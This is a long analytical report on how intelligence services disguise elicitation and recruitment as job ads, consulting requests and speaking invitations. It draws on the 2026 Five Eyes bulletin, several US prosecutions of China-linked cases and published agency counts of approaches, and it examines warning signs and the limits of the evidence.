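# Recognizing covert intelligence collection disguised as routine expert outreach

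## How intelligence collection borrows the form of ordinary professional contact

Intelligence services sometimes collect information by asking people for it under a false pretext. An officer, or somebody working for the officer, contacts a person who knows something useful and poses as a recruiter, consultant, journalist or fellow researcher. Some hacking groups do the same. The person contacted sees a professional request and may well answer it as one.

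Expert outreach is any unsolicited professional contact that asks a person for knowledge. It is a convenient pretext for intelligence collection because genuine outreach is so common. Almost anyone with a speciality receives it, and a single week might bring a recruiter's message, an offer of a paid consulting call, a reporter's question, a survey and a request to review a manuscript. A hostile approach can look like any of these, and the sender has good reason to make it look ordinary.

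Elicitation is the trade term for drawing information out of a person through seemingly ordinary conversation, without revealing the real purpose. The FBI's public guidance page *Elicitation Techniques* emphasizes getting facts that are not readily available while avoiding suspicion that anyone wants them. The FBI's brochure, preserved in blog.cyberwar.nl's *FBI web page and brochure on elicitation techniques* (2015), covers phone calls and written exchanges as well as conversation in person. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), written for university researchers, includes "professional requests" and flattery among the techniques.

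Elicitation may end after one pleasant phone call, if that is all the asker wanted. Recruitment goes further and turns the contact into a continuing source, usually for payment. Either can involve a cover company, a real or invented firm that hides who is asking, and a persona, an invented or stolen identity used to make contact. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and countering these activities. The official US definition, on an FBI slide, also includes protection against sabotage and against intelligence activity for international terrorists.

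Suppose a harbour engineer gets an email from a consultancy asking which of two port upgrades the ministry will probably fund first. If the email links to a questionnaire behind a fake login page, it is spear phishing, a message tailored to one person to make them open a link or file or give up a password. The sender does not care about the ports. If there is no link and the consultancy is a front for a foreign navy's planners, the email is elicitation. The sender wants the answer itself, so security software has nothing to detect and the engineer has no sense of having lost anything. If the consultancy is genuine and has a client who sells cranes, the same question in the same words is market research. Elicitation differs from open research only in who is asking and why, and the engineer can't tell either from the text of the email.

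Real approaches can mix the types. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes how two consultancies wrote to ICIJ reporters after it published an investigation of China's repression of its critics abroad. One offered $300 for commentary articles, plus bonuses. When the sender moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. The other consultancy asked for "professional insights" on a draft document about transnational repression and sent a link that resembled ones Chinese state-backed hackers had used before. The sender may have wanted the comments, the reporter's password, or both.

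### Why honest outreach looks much the same

Expert networks are firms that sell access to specialists. When an investor or a manufacturer wants to talk to someone who knows a market, the network finds a specialist, who earns an hourly fee. The client often stays unnamed for an ordinary commercial reason. A fund thinking of buying a stake in a company does not want the company's suppliers and former managers to hear of it. Recruiters also withhold employers' names, at least at first, and they flatter people to get replies.

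The features that might alarm a careful reader are also normal in legitimate expert outreach. In *Covert Connections*, Lisenbee quotes a LinkedIn message he received as a US Air Force officer. A stranger said they had a client "researching security solutions", proposed a call of about an hour, and mentioned a typical rate of $200 to $300. Lisenbee counts it among the suspicious messages he has received, which is a sensible default for someone in his job, but an ordinary expert network could have sent the same message.

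Confirming that a recruiter is real does not always rule out an intelligence approach. On 18 November 2025 MI5, the British domestic security service, warned Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles that had been contacting people in Westminster. Officials believed the profiles belonged to legitimate headhunters who worked for Chinese intelligence, according to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*. In MI5's alert, as described in *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, a headhunter living in China makes the first contact, then passes the target to an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The officer poses as a manager or client of a Chinese company, which may be genuine or fictitious. One of the headhunters had offered James Price, a former government adviser, part-time work on behalf of a battery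 company. Price took the message for "either spam or something more malicious" and ignored it.

*CI Elicitation*, a pamphlet by US counterintelligence staff for people whom foreign services may target, says you never know whether the other person is passing the time or gathering intelligence.

### Five stages, from advertisement to payment

On 3 June 2026 the domestic security services of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a joint bulletin on approaches by China's military intelligence services. The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets* contains only the bulletin, while *Safeguarding our secrets* from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) adds further advice.

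The agencies say the people at risk include holders of security clearances and military personnel, including those stationed in the Indo-Pacific. They also name a much broader group with "indirect or peripheral access" to government information: academics, journalists, freelance writers, think-tank employees and anyone with links to the defence, security, policy or economic sectors. MI5 had already described a similar interest in people one step removed from the politicians Chinese officers most wanted to reach. CSIS adds the friends and family of people in sensitive jobs.

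The sequence in the bulletin begins with a job advertisement for a foreign policy or defence analyst, posted on LinkedIn, the job site Indeed or the freelance marketplace Upwork. The advertiser appears to be a consultancy, think tank or human resources firm and claims to be based outside China. Once résumés arrive, recruiters rank applicants by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information, and so decide whom to pursue before contacting anyone.

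A plausible recruiter then interviews some candidates online, asking about their contacts in government or, if they are in the military, about their role, their unit's activities, and their home base or ship. These questions would seem strange in casual conversation with a stranger, but candidates come to a job interview prepared to show what they know and whom they know. The recruiter learns roughly what access each candidate has, and presumably gets some idea of how freely the candidate talks.

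The recruiter then asks for a trial report on a topic such as China's bilateral relations, defence in the Indo-Pacific or international trade. It looks like any other work sample, and a competent analyst could write it from public sources. Lisenbee quotes the observation that writing such a short report is legal in many Western countries so long as it reveals no secrets. The report's content may be worth very little to the other side, which learns more from seeing whether the writer delivers, how well they know the subject, and whether they volunteer unpublished detail. In MI5's account of the civilian service's method, a "tasking relationship" begins once the target has written this first report.

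The recruiter then explains that further reports need more privileged information, and at some point suggests moving the conversation to a more "secure" platform, typically an encrypted messaging app. The move is easy for the recipient, and honest consultants suggest it too, but it takes the exchange off a site whose staff could notice the account and close it. Officials call the information sought at this stage "non-public", which can mislead people because the term covers anything not openly available, whether or not it is classified or a trade secret. CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms being used to target Five Eyes nationals* (2026), the release that announced the bulletin in Canada, expressly includes unclassified information on government policy. The person's responses show the recruiter what information they can access and how far they will go.

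This stage is hard to notice because it escalates gradually. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* describes requests that start with an article or report on a benign topic and later turn sensitive. By the time candidates realize what they are dealing with, they have often already shared things they would otherwise have kept back.

The agencies list payment last, but recruits are paid for each report, so in practice payments must overlap with requests. Recruits receive from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, with more offered for more sensitive material. The money arrives through services such as PayPal or Wise, by Western Union or in cryptocurrency, often from the account of somebody the recruit has never met. Being paid gives the recruit good reason to believe the job is real, and the recruit's acceptance gives the recruiter evidence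 that the arrangement will last. Accepting payment may also give the recruit a reason to keep quiet, because obtaining a "material benefit" from a foreign intelligence service is an offence under the UK's National Security Act.

Elicitation becomes recruitment somewhere between the trial report and the second or third payment, usually without anyone saying so. CSIS notes that recruiters may never reveal their true affiliation, because this lets the target plausibly deny having known. A person can become a regular source without ever being told who the client is.

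The five stages are a composite, and the agencies attach no individual cases to them. They report only that they have identified people who took part and that prosecutions, job losses and revoked clearances followed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the account "entirely fabricated" in a statement to The Record for its article *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. However, the sequence fits earlier descriptions fairly well. MI5's alert of November 2025 described nearly the same routine, used by a different Chinese service. *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, likewise described written reports on innocuous topics, followed by demands for non-public material. But these agencies are allies that share information with one another, so their agreement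 is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be.

### From messages to job advertisements

In older guidance, the recruiter makes the first move. *Think before you link*, from Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), describes hostile actors who pose as recruiters or talent agents and approach people with enticing opportunities. In the bulletin, the target makes the first move by answering an advertisement. The Record presents this as a change that the agencies reported, from contacting people on LinkedIn to waiting for them to apply. In the bulletin, the agencies write that Chinese military intelligence uses "an increasingly wide array" of networking sites and job platforms, but they do not mention such a shift.

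In October 2025, MI5 head Ken McCallum said that schemes using bogus job ads had evolved from LinkedIn approaches exposed in 2023, according to The European Conservative's *China Using Bogus Job Ads to Recruit British Spies, MI5 Reveals*. Police Scotland's public notice *Applicant Beware* (2026) calls the use of job platforms to attract applicants with access "a method deployed at scale".

The advertisements have probably added to the direct messages rather than replaced them. The two headhunters MI5 named in November 2025 were still writing to parliamentary staff unprompted, and ICIJ's reporters were approached without having applied for anything. CSIS's four-stage account, which accompanies the Canadian edition of the bulletin, still begins with proxies who choose and research a target before anyone makes an approach.

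People tend to distrust unsolicited email, as Police Scotland points out. An advertisement removes that reason for suspicion because the applicant starts the conversation and wants something from it. Finding informants used to be a long and meticulous process, as researchers at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) observe, and social media platforms have made it much easier. Advertisements also save the collector work because candidates sort themselves, at least roughly, by interest and background.

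The résumés are useful intelligence even if nothing follows. A typical one lists employers, dates, projects, places, languages and a phone number, and applicants for defence work have an incentive to mention a clearance. It also shows that the applicant is looking for a new job and perhaps for money. In one case that Lisenbee cites, an agent of Chinese intelligence posted one fake advertisement and received more than 400 résumés, 90 per cent of them from US military and government personnel with clearances. An applicant who grows suspicious after the first reply and withdraws has already handed over the résumé.

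### Small pieces

People who get such a request can't reliably judge it by asking whether their answer would do any harm, though most will reasonably ask that. Items that are harmless one by one can be combined into a sensitive picture, which is called aggregation. The British security minister, Dan Jarvis, told the House of Commons that China has "a low threshold" for what it considers valuable and gathers individual pieces to build a wider picture (Hansard, *China Espionage*, 2025). The National Protective Security Authority, the part of MI5 that advises organisations, compares this to a jigsaw and counts a person's network of contacts among the pieces.

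The harbour engineer's guess about ministry funding reveals little by itself, but a naval planner who combines it with a dredging contractor's remark about water depth and a retired official's opinion on the likely completion date can estimate when the port will take larger ships. None of the three has disclosed a secret. Only the person who holds all the answers can see what they add up to, so recipients who rely on their own sense of what is sensitive will tend to answer when they shouldn't. Two intelligence specialists at the US Air War College told Lisenbee that even information five years old can still fill gaps for an adversary.

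If any fact might be the missing piece, the idea of aggregation can't help an expert choose which emails to answer, and following it literally would rule out most professional conversation. In the bulletin, the agencies assert that unclassified items can form "a comprehensive operational picture", but they give no worked example. The principle is logically sound, but it is harder to establish how often collectors actually assemble something valuable from such items.

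### What the evidence would have to show

Whether these approaches happen, whether they work, and whether recipients can recognize them are separate questions, and evidence on one may not bear on the others. Court records can show in detail what a recruiter sent and what the recruit gave in return, but prosecutors bring cases where the approach had some success, so the records omit the hundreds of people who deleted the same message. Official warnings and counts cover far more approaches but usually stop at the first contact. Researchers who trace the websites of cover companies, or obtain logs of what operators typed into AI chatbots, get a rare view of the sender's side but little evidence of who replied. Incident reports on hacking groups document fake interview and research requests that somebody caught.

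Experiments come closest to measuring whether elicitation works, because the experimenter knows what the participant was supposed to withhold. In some, an AI system now asks the questions, which helps show whether a patient, well-informed conversation still requires a trained officer. But participants seldom have real secrets to protect, so the results may not apply to people who do, such as staff at a frontier AI lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models). Researchers can survey such people about the outreach they have received, but respondents can report as hostile only what they recognized as hostile.

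To judge whether an approach is hostile, a recipient who notices an unnamed client or a generous fee needs both evidence about hostile messages and some idea of the base rate. The base rate is the share of all approaches of that type, with or without warning signs, that are hostile. Estimating it requires counting honest requests too, and counterintelligence agencies have little reason to collect those.

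## What prosecutions and other documented recruitments show

Court records contain the fullest public accounts of successful recruitments, because prosecutors have to set out who asked for what, when, and how much was paid. Some of these records are more reliable than others. Juries convicted Kevin Mallory and Xu Yanjun after trials in which defence lawyers could challenge the evidence. Korbein Schultz pleaded guilty to every charge. Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, pleaded guilty and agreed to a statement of facts with the government. No trial has tested the FBI's allegations about 13 consulting-firm websites that US authorities seized in June 2026.

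Schultz and Mallory supplied information, while Yeo and Xu did the recruiting, so the four cases cover both ends of the exchange.

### A soldier with a consulting client

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) dates almost every step of Schultz's case, which makes it the easiest to follow. Schultz was a US Army sergeant and intelligence analyst. Shortly after he received a top-secret clearance, someone contacted him through a website for freelance work, according to the Justice Department release on his sentence. The contact, whom prosecutors call Conspirator A, claimed to live in Hong Kong and work for a geopolitical consulting firm.

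On 25 June 2022 Conspirator A asked Schultz what the United States could learn from Russia's war in Ukraine about defending Taiwan. Think tanks routinely commission papers on that subject, and a competent writer could produce one from newspapers. Schultz sent a draft on 6 July and received $200. Two days later he told Conspirator A he wanted a long-term partnership.

On 12 July, seventeen days after the first assignment and six days after the first payment, Conspirator A changed the request, asking for documents that were not open-source and adding that open-source material would earn less. Two weeks later the subject had narrowed to HIMARS, a mobile rocket launcher, and Conspirator A was offering more for "internal-only" material. On 4 August Schultz photographed a computer screen showing a combat rescue helicopter manual with a banner limiting it to US government and defence personnel.

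The more sensitive requests came with instructions for secrecy. In late July the two discussed keeping their messages untraceable and describing the payments as "car customization". In August Conspirator A told Schultz to get a new phone and open an account on a foreign messaging app. Documents marked as controlled unclassified information, a US government label for restricted but unclassified material, would usually bring $1,000 each, and classified material would bring more. Schultz repeatedly promised to look for classified material, though the Justice Department's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy* describes the dozens of documents he sent as restricted but unclassified.

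Conspirator A also wanted a second source. In September 2022 he suggested finding a "third partner", and Schultz began recruiting a friend, an analyst at the US military command that covers China. Conspirator A called the friend's first paper "too simple". In May 2023 he proposed meeting at a Formula 1 race abroad and making Schultz a "senior partner". In August 2023 the two discussed the arrest of two US Navy sailors for passing information to Chinese intelligence, and Conspirator A advised more care.

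Schultz received about $42,000 in 14 payments and handed over at least 92 documents, or roughly $450 per document. The indictment does not explain how investigators found him. They arrested him in March 2024, he pleaded guilty that August, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in prison.

His dealings closely match the sequence in the Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026, except that payment came before the sensitive requests and continued throughout. The agencies very likely had cases like this one in mind when they wrote the bulletin, so the match doesn't independently confirm it.

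### A recruiter's own account

Chinese intelligence first approached Yeo, himself a recruiter, through his academic work. In 2015 he was a doctoral student in public policy at the National University of Singapore and gave a presentation in Beijing on politics in Southeast Asia. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo agreed to, people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese military. He refused but kept working for the operatives.

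His handlers asked for non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt". The early assignments concerned Southeast Asia and the later ones the United States, including the Department of Commerce, the trade war and artificial intelligence. More than once, all his contacts gave him the same assignment, so he guessed that one central office in Beijing was distributing the questions.

In 2018 an operative told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo borrowed the name of a prominent American consultancy, so an applicant who searched for it would have found a real firm. He told investigators that the advertisement drew more than 400 résumés, 90 per cent of them from Americans with security clearances. Both figures rest on his account, although later reports often repeat them as fact.

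He also searched a professional networking site for people whose job descriptions suggested useful access. Once he had contacted a few, the site's ordinary feature for finding colleagues began to suggest similar people. He checked the new suggestions almost every day, and told investigators that it felt almost like an addiction.

His handlers advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, had money troubles or had children to support, and whether the two of them got on well. Three Americans appear in the statement, without names:

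- A civilian working on the F-35B fighter programme for the US Air Force told Yeo about his financial troubles. He wrote a report and also gave Yeo information on what Japan's purchase of F-35s would mean for the region.
- An Army officer assigned to the Pentagon answered the fake advertisement. He told Yeo that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatized him. Yeo paid him at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and sent the money to the officer's wife's bank account.
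- A State Department employee who disliked his job and worried about money wrote about a serving member of the US cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000. He feared that discovery would cost him his pension.

Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia. A political risk firm might well commission reports on the same subjects, except perhaps the cabinet member. Nothing in the statement indicates that he asked these three recruits for classified material. He planned to ask the Army officer first. An operative had offered him more money if he could make the officer a permanent source, and in November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States intending to request classified information and admit whom he worked for. Law enforcement officers stopped him at the airport, questioned him and later arrested him. The statement doesn't explain what had led them to him.

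Yeo's case is the best documented example of paid reporting that stopped before anyone asked for a secret. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*. The sentence was short partly because he was charged with acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the US authorities.

### A former spy who saw through the cover

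Mallory had been a CIA case officer, so recruiting sources had once been his job. His clearance ended in 2012. When someone contacted him on LinkedIn in 2017, he was running a consulting firm and struggling financially, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former CIA officer gets 20 years in prison for selling secrets* (2019).

Accounts of that contact differ. The Examiner describes an intelligence officer who claimed to represent a think tank. A memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes a Chinese national posing as a headhunter (FDD, 2025). Both accounts would fit the handover from headhunter to officer that MI5 later described.

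In March and April 2017, Mallory travelled to Shanghai and met Michael Yang, who presented himself as a think-tank employee. According to the Justice Department, Mallory said he quickly concluded that Yang was a Chinese intelligence officer. He continued the contact anyway, and on 5 May he wrote to Yang, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019).

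Mallory therefore did not move from consulting to espionage through requests that escalated too gradually for him to notice. The consulting cover gave both men a respectable reason to meet, but it hardly mattered after that. Mallory received $25,000. His scheme began to unravel when he returned from Shanghai with $16,500 in undeclared cash, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘My object is to be paid’*. Prosecutors argued that he had tried to expose people who had secretly worked for the CIA. They asked for a life sentence, the defence asked for ten years, and the judge gave him twenty, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Ex-CIA officer gets 20 years for spying for China*.

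### Invitations to speak

An invitation to give a university talk differs from a request for a consulting report. Academics and engineers see the invitation as an honour, the host normally pays for travel, and the speaker expects questions afterwards.

Xu was a deputy division director at China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said that from December 2013 he and others recruited experts from aviation companies and paid them stipends to visit China, supposedly to give university presentations (Fortune, 2022). One of the experts was David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio who had grown up in China. According to the television station KOAA, Xu's side found and first contacted Zheng through LinkedIn, and in 2017 he accepted a free trip to speak about the company's engines at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

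The university and the audience were real. In January 2018 Xu asked the engineer for specifications and information about design processes. By then the FBI was investigating and GE Aviation was cooperating, so the engineer sent a short document chosen for the purpose. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and suggested a meeting in Europe. Belgian authorities detained Xu that year, and he became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison (*Chinese spy Xu Yanjun jailed for 20 years for stealing tech*, South China Morning Post, 2022). Prosecutors had sought 25 years.

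The later messages in Xu's case show what he wanted and how he asked for it, but not what an unsupervised engineer would have given him. Some would presumably have balked at the file list, and others might have sent it.

Western intelligence services also use academic cover, but few cases reach court because governments rarely prosecute their own officers for deceiving foreigners. The journalist Daniel Golden reports in *Spy Schools* (2017) that the CIA spent millions of dollars staging scientific conferences around the world to meet Iranian nuclear scientists outside Iran. The agency hoped to delay Iran's nuclear programme by persuading them to defect.

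In the operation Golden describes in most detail, the CIA used a front business to fund a conference at a foreign research centre. The centre did not know where the money came from, and the speakers did not know the conference's purpose. Operatives worked among the kitchen staff. One night, while a scientist's guards slept, an officer knocked on the scientist's hotel room door, said he was from the CIA and asked him to leave for the United States.

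Golden's account rests on interviews rather than sworn documents, so it is weaker evidence than the agreed facts in Yeo's case. But the operation it describes would defeat most of the checks a careful academic might make. The scientist could have looked up the research centre, the programme and the other speakers and found that all of them were genuine. Only the sponsor was false, and few invitees investigate who is funding an event.

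The CIA also dropped the pretence much sooner than Yeo did. Its officer needed a few minutes alone with the scientist to get a decision, so he identified himself at the door. Yeo's handlers wanted a series of reports, so it was better if the writers kept believing the reports were for Asian clients.

### Thirteen consulting websites

On 10 June 2026, a week after the Five Eyes bulletin, the Justice Department announced that federal authorities had seized 13 internet domains that suspected Chinese agents had used to approach Americans with access to sensitive information. The details below are allegations from an FBI affidavit. The operators deny that any foreign government was involved, and the department's release includes no denial from them on the other points.

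According to the affidavit, the operators began setting up fake consulting companies in November 2023. Most had generic consultancy names, such as Centrik Global Consulting and Catalyst Global Solutions, but the operators presented two as peace foundations. They advertised posts such as "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant" on Upwork, Expertia AI, Hubstaff Talent, Wellfound and Post Job Free. SecurityWeek quotes a passage of the affidavit that also mentions LinkedIn. Applicants who looked up the employer would find a website.

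The operators invented some of the people who represented the company and used the stolen identities of real people for the rest. They used AI-generated photographs, so an applicant who searches for a picture online won't find that it was taken from someone else's profile. A stolen identity also protects the operator, because a search for the name turns up a real career.

Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the companies look legitimate. Consultants sign them routinely, and a scrupulous person may find them reassuring. They may also discourage a recruit from showing the work to a colleague who would find it odd, though the Justice Department mentions only the appearance of legitimacy.

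Recruiters then pressed candidates for "exclusive" or "insider" information. They paid relatively large sums for research reports, using online accounts in the names of fictitious people. They also moved money from overseas into the United States and used cryptocurrency to conceal its source. The alleged crimes are conspiracy to bribe current and former officials, identity theft and international money laundering, but not espionage. Bribery law can apply when an official sells restricted material that isn't classified, and prosecutors also used it against Schultz.

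It is less certain what the operators obtained. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the fake companies persuaded officials to sell sensitive information. But it is unclear whether anyone handed over classified material, according to the broadcaster KION. KION also reports that the FBI believes the operators, all of them overseas, were acting "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government. Some of those denying a government connection could therefore be sincere, since a person hired to run a consulting website may know as little about the final client as the analysts who write for it.

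The affidavit covers only one group of sites. Outside researchers have since found many more that look suspicious, and *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox?* (Singh, 2026) mentions over 100.

### When a recipient could have noticed

In all four prosecuted cases, the first contact came on or through an ordinary professional website. Each recruiter chose the target for their access, and Schultz heard from his supposed client soon after he received his clearance. Mallory had been out of government for more than four years, so past access was enough in his case. The first task was usually a written report or a talk for a client or host whom the target couldn't really check.

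These features would not have helped much at the time. Schultz's first payment was $200 for a paper, no more than an ordinary expert network may pay for an hour's call, so it would not have looked suspiciously generous. Newspapers were asking the same questions about Ukraine, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Yeo's interest in his recruits' families and frustrations might have seemed like the friendliness of a good headhunter, who also wants to know whether a candidate is unhappy at work.

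Schultz's exchange became plainly abnormal on 12 July 2022, when the client attached a higher price to material because the public could not get it. An honest client may want original analysis and will pay more for a better analyst, but it is hard to think of one who pays according to the restriction marked on a document. An unscrupulous investor might, but the seller could also lose his job or face criminal charges for supplying him. By then Schultz didn't need to work out whether his client was a Chinese intelligence officer, because he should have refused either way.

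Secrecy about payment is nearly as good a sign and appears in more cases. Schultz disguised his income as earnings from car work, Yeo paid the Army officer through the man's wife, Mallory carried undeclared cash, and the website operators allegedly paid from accounts in invented names. Xu's stipends are the exception, because an engineer who gives a talk abroad expects his expenses and perhaps a fee, so nobody needed to disguise the payment.

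Both signs come late, though. By the time Conspirator A mentioned prices, Schultz had completed a paper, accepted money and proposed a long-term partnership. Yeo's writers may never have reached that point, because he had not yet asked them for anything classified. The F-35 employee might have checked every question against a list of prohibited subjects and found no clear match. The Army officer might have wondered about the payment to his wife, but a freelancer with a joint household could find an innocent explanation for that.

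Zheng's position is closest to that of an engineer at a frontier AI lab, because Xu wanted a company's engineering knowledge rather than state secrets. The invitation gave Zheng little reason for suspicion, except that it was free and concerned his employer's products. Xu's later request for specifications was a much clearer warning sign. A rule that staff must clear outside talks with their employer would have raised the question of whether the invitation was suspicious earlier, even if the engineer trusted his hosts.

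Some recruits recognized or suspected what was happening. Mallory identified Yang as an intelligence officer almost at once. Schultz suspected that Conspirator A had links to the Chinese government and taught other soldiers how to protect restricted documents. In about February 2023, after more than six months of selling documents, he signed a memorandum accepting that he had to report suspicious approaches within 24 hours. The State Department employee worried about his pension. Training people to spot warning signs would have done little for Mallory or Schultz, who needed a reason to stop, or perhaps an easy way to report what they had already done.

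### People who never reach court

Defendants will tend to be people who understood roughly what they were doing, so prosecutions don't show that most targets notice and carry on for the money. The law on espionage and bribery depends largely on what the defendant knew or intended, and prosecutors seldom have a case against somebody who was honestly deceived. A retired official who wrote two harmless papers for a "Singapore consultancy" and then lost interest has probably committed no crime. His messages won't appear in an indictment, and neither will those of an engineer who answered three questions after a conference talk.

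Court records can't give even a rough success rate, because they also leave out people who ignored an approach. The nearest case is Yeo's advertisement, which drew more than 400 résumés. One recruit in the agreed statement is known to have answered it. Dividing one by 400 would be misleading, because Yeo passed on only the résumés he thought his handlers would like, the statement doesn't give the number of applicants he wrote to, and both sides expressly left out some of the facts they knew. The applicants had also answered an advertisement, so they were more willing than people who receive an unsolicited message.

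Successful recruitments that were never detected are also missing from the record, and nobody can count them. Among the known cases, Schultz worked with Conspirator A for about 20 months before his arrest, and Yeo worked for Chinese intelligence for four or five years. The consulting websites, if the affidavit is right, had been operating since late 2023. Because detection is this slow, other recruitments are probably under way at any given moment, but we can't tell from these cases how many.

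How cases come to light affects what the public learns. Mallory's undeclared cash exposed him, and officers caught Yeo at an airport and Xu in Belgium. Recruiters who stay at home, as the operators of the 13 websites apparently did, are much harder to arrest, so the authorities seized the domains instead. Recruits who never travel and take modest payments online may also be underrepresented, although investigators can find them, as they did Schultz. The most visible targets are people who received large or odd payments and sent documents they clearly shouldn't have. Readers who don't see themselves in Schultz or Mallory may wrongly conclude that nobody would approach them.

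The four prosecutions are all American and all concern Chinese intelligence. American courts publish indictments and plea documents fairly readily, whereas a journalist revealed the CIA's conferences. The records therefore can't establish which countries use professional cover most, but they show that it has worked on people who should have known better, including a former CIA case officer and a soldier who taught others the rules.

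## What official warnings and counts show

Prosecutions leave out almost everyone who ignored an approach. Security services probably know more about those people, since an officer who has identified one fake profile can try to trace who else it contacted. Several services have announced totals, and another total leaked.

| Where and when | Agency | Figure | Period | What the agency counted | Method published? |
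|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | BfV, the domestic intelligence service | Over 10,000 | Not given; the research took nine months | Citizens whom fake LinkedIn profiles contacted | No, but BfV released some of the profiles |
| France, 2018 | French intelligence, in a leaked report | About 4,000 | Not given | People whom fake LinkedIn accounts approached | No |
| UK, 2021 | MI5 | Over 10,000 | Five years | People or approaches, depending on the statement | No |
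| UK, 2023 | MI5 | Over 20,000 | Not given | People whom Chinese spies tried to contact online | No |
| UK, 2026 | MI5 | Over 100 | Not given | Academics who worked on projects that Chinese intelligence funded | No |

The agencies have not explained whether they counted connection requests, messages or exchanges in which the target replied, and the choice could greatly change a total. A connection request takes one click to send, and many people accept them from strangers. If an operator's persona collects 1,000 connections and then messages ten of them, the count could be 1,000 or ten, depending on the definition.

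BfV gave the most detail. According to Ynetnews, it described fake headhunters, consultants, think-tank staff and scholars who wanted to know about users' habits, hobbies and political interests. BfV's head, Hans-Georg Maassen, called it a "broad-based attempt" to infiltrate parliaments, ministries and government agencies, according to the BBC's *German spy agency warns of Chinese LinkedIn espionage*. *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media* (Aaltola, 2019) notes that BfV published eight of the accounts. If those eight had made all the contacts, each would have reached about 1,250 people, which is much easier with connection requests than with individual letters. BfV may well have known of other accounts that it did not publish.

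The public learned the French number only through press reports of the leak. Aaltola adds that the targets included civil servants and company executives. He also mentions that American officials spoke of thousands of targets in August 2018, without giving an exact total, and that confidential cases in Finland involved "at least several" foreign policy experts. The Finnish number is tiny, but Aaltola, an outside researcher, had reviewed LinkedIn messages that the targets received and could see what the approaches consisted of.

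### One British figure, described four ways

The British figure of 10,000 means different things in different statements. BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* counts 10,000 UK nationals approached on LinkedIn over five years by fake profiles linked to hostile states. Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts* reports more than 10,000 "cases" over the same period, which MI5 considered a conservative estimate. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), McCallum spoke of "over 10,000 disguised approaches". A 2022 British government announcement, *New app to counter malicious approaches online*, counts over 10,000 people targeted "in the last year" on sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook.

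The number of people approached can differ from the number of approaches, because one persona may write to the same official several times. The period matters even more. Ten thousand over five years is about 2,000 a year, so the 2022 version implies a rate five times as high. Somebody probably left out the five-year period, though a new count could have reached the same round number.

In 2023 McCallum told the BBC that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in the UK, according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*. This does not establish that the problem had doubled in two years, because the 2021 figure covered hostile states in general and did not name China, according to The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers*. The 2023 figure also has no starting date, so it could be a new count or a running total that includes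 some of the earlier approaches.

The newest British count is of more than 100 UK-linked academics who had contributed to projects of the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), on subjects including artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files). MI5 warned universities about CGTRI on 30 September 2026, saying it exists mainly to fund research that improves the technical capability of China's Ministry of State Security. *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes MI5 as saying that some of the academics may not know who was paying.

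These academics had done the work, whereas the 10,000 and 20,000 may include people who never opened the message. MI5's new number is the only one in the table that measures participation. It still isn't enough to calculate a success rate, because nobody has published how many academics declined, and many of those who took part probably joined through a Chinese colleague's project without hearing from the institute at all.

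The alert also changed the academics' legal position. Under the National Security Act, a person commits an offence by assisting a foreign intelligence service if they know, or reasonably ought to know, that their conduct is likely to do so. Stan (2026) notes in *'Imaginary and purely fabricated'* that MI5 has now made the institute's ties public. An academic who keeps working with the institute will find it harder to plead ignorance.

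### What American contractors report

The United States comes closer to keeping a running count. Companies that hold classified contracts have to report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees their security. Typically, an employee who receives an odd email tells the company's security officer, who files a suspicious contact report for DCSA's analysts to assess.

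DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* counts 6,026 such reports across about 13,000 facilities in fiscal year 2018. An incident qualified if analysts saw at least an even chance that somebody had tried to get unauthorized access to sensitive or classified material, or to compromise an employee with a clearance. So up to half of the incidents near that threshold could have been innocent. The total also means that more than half of the facilities had no qualifying report that year. Perhaps nobody approached them, or their staff didn't notice or didn't report it.

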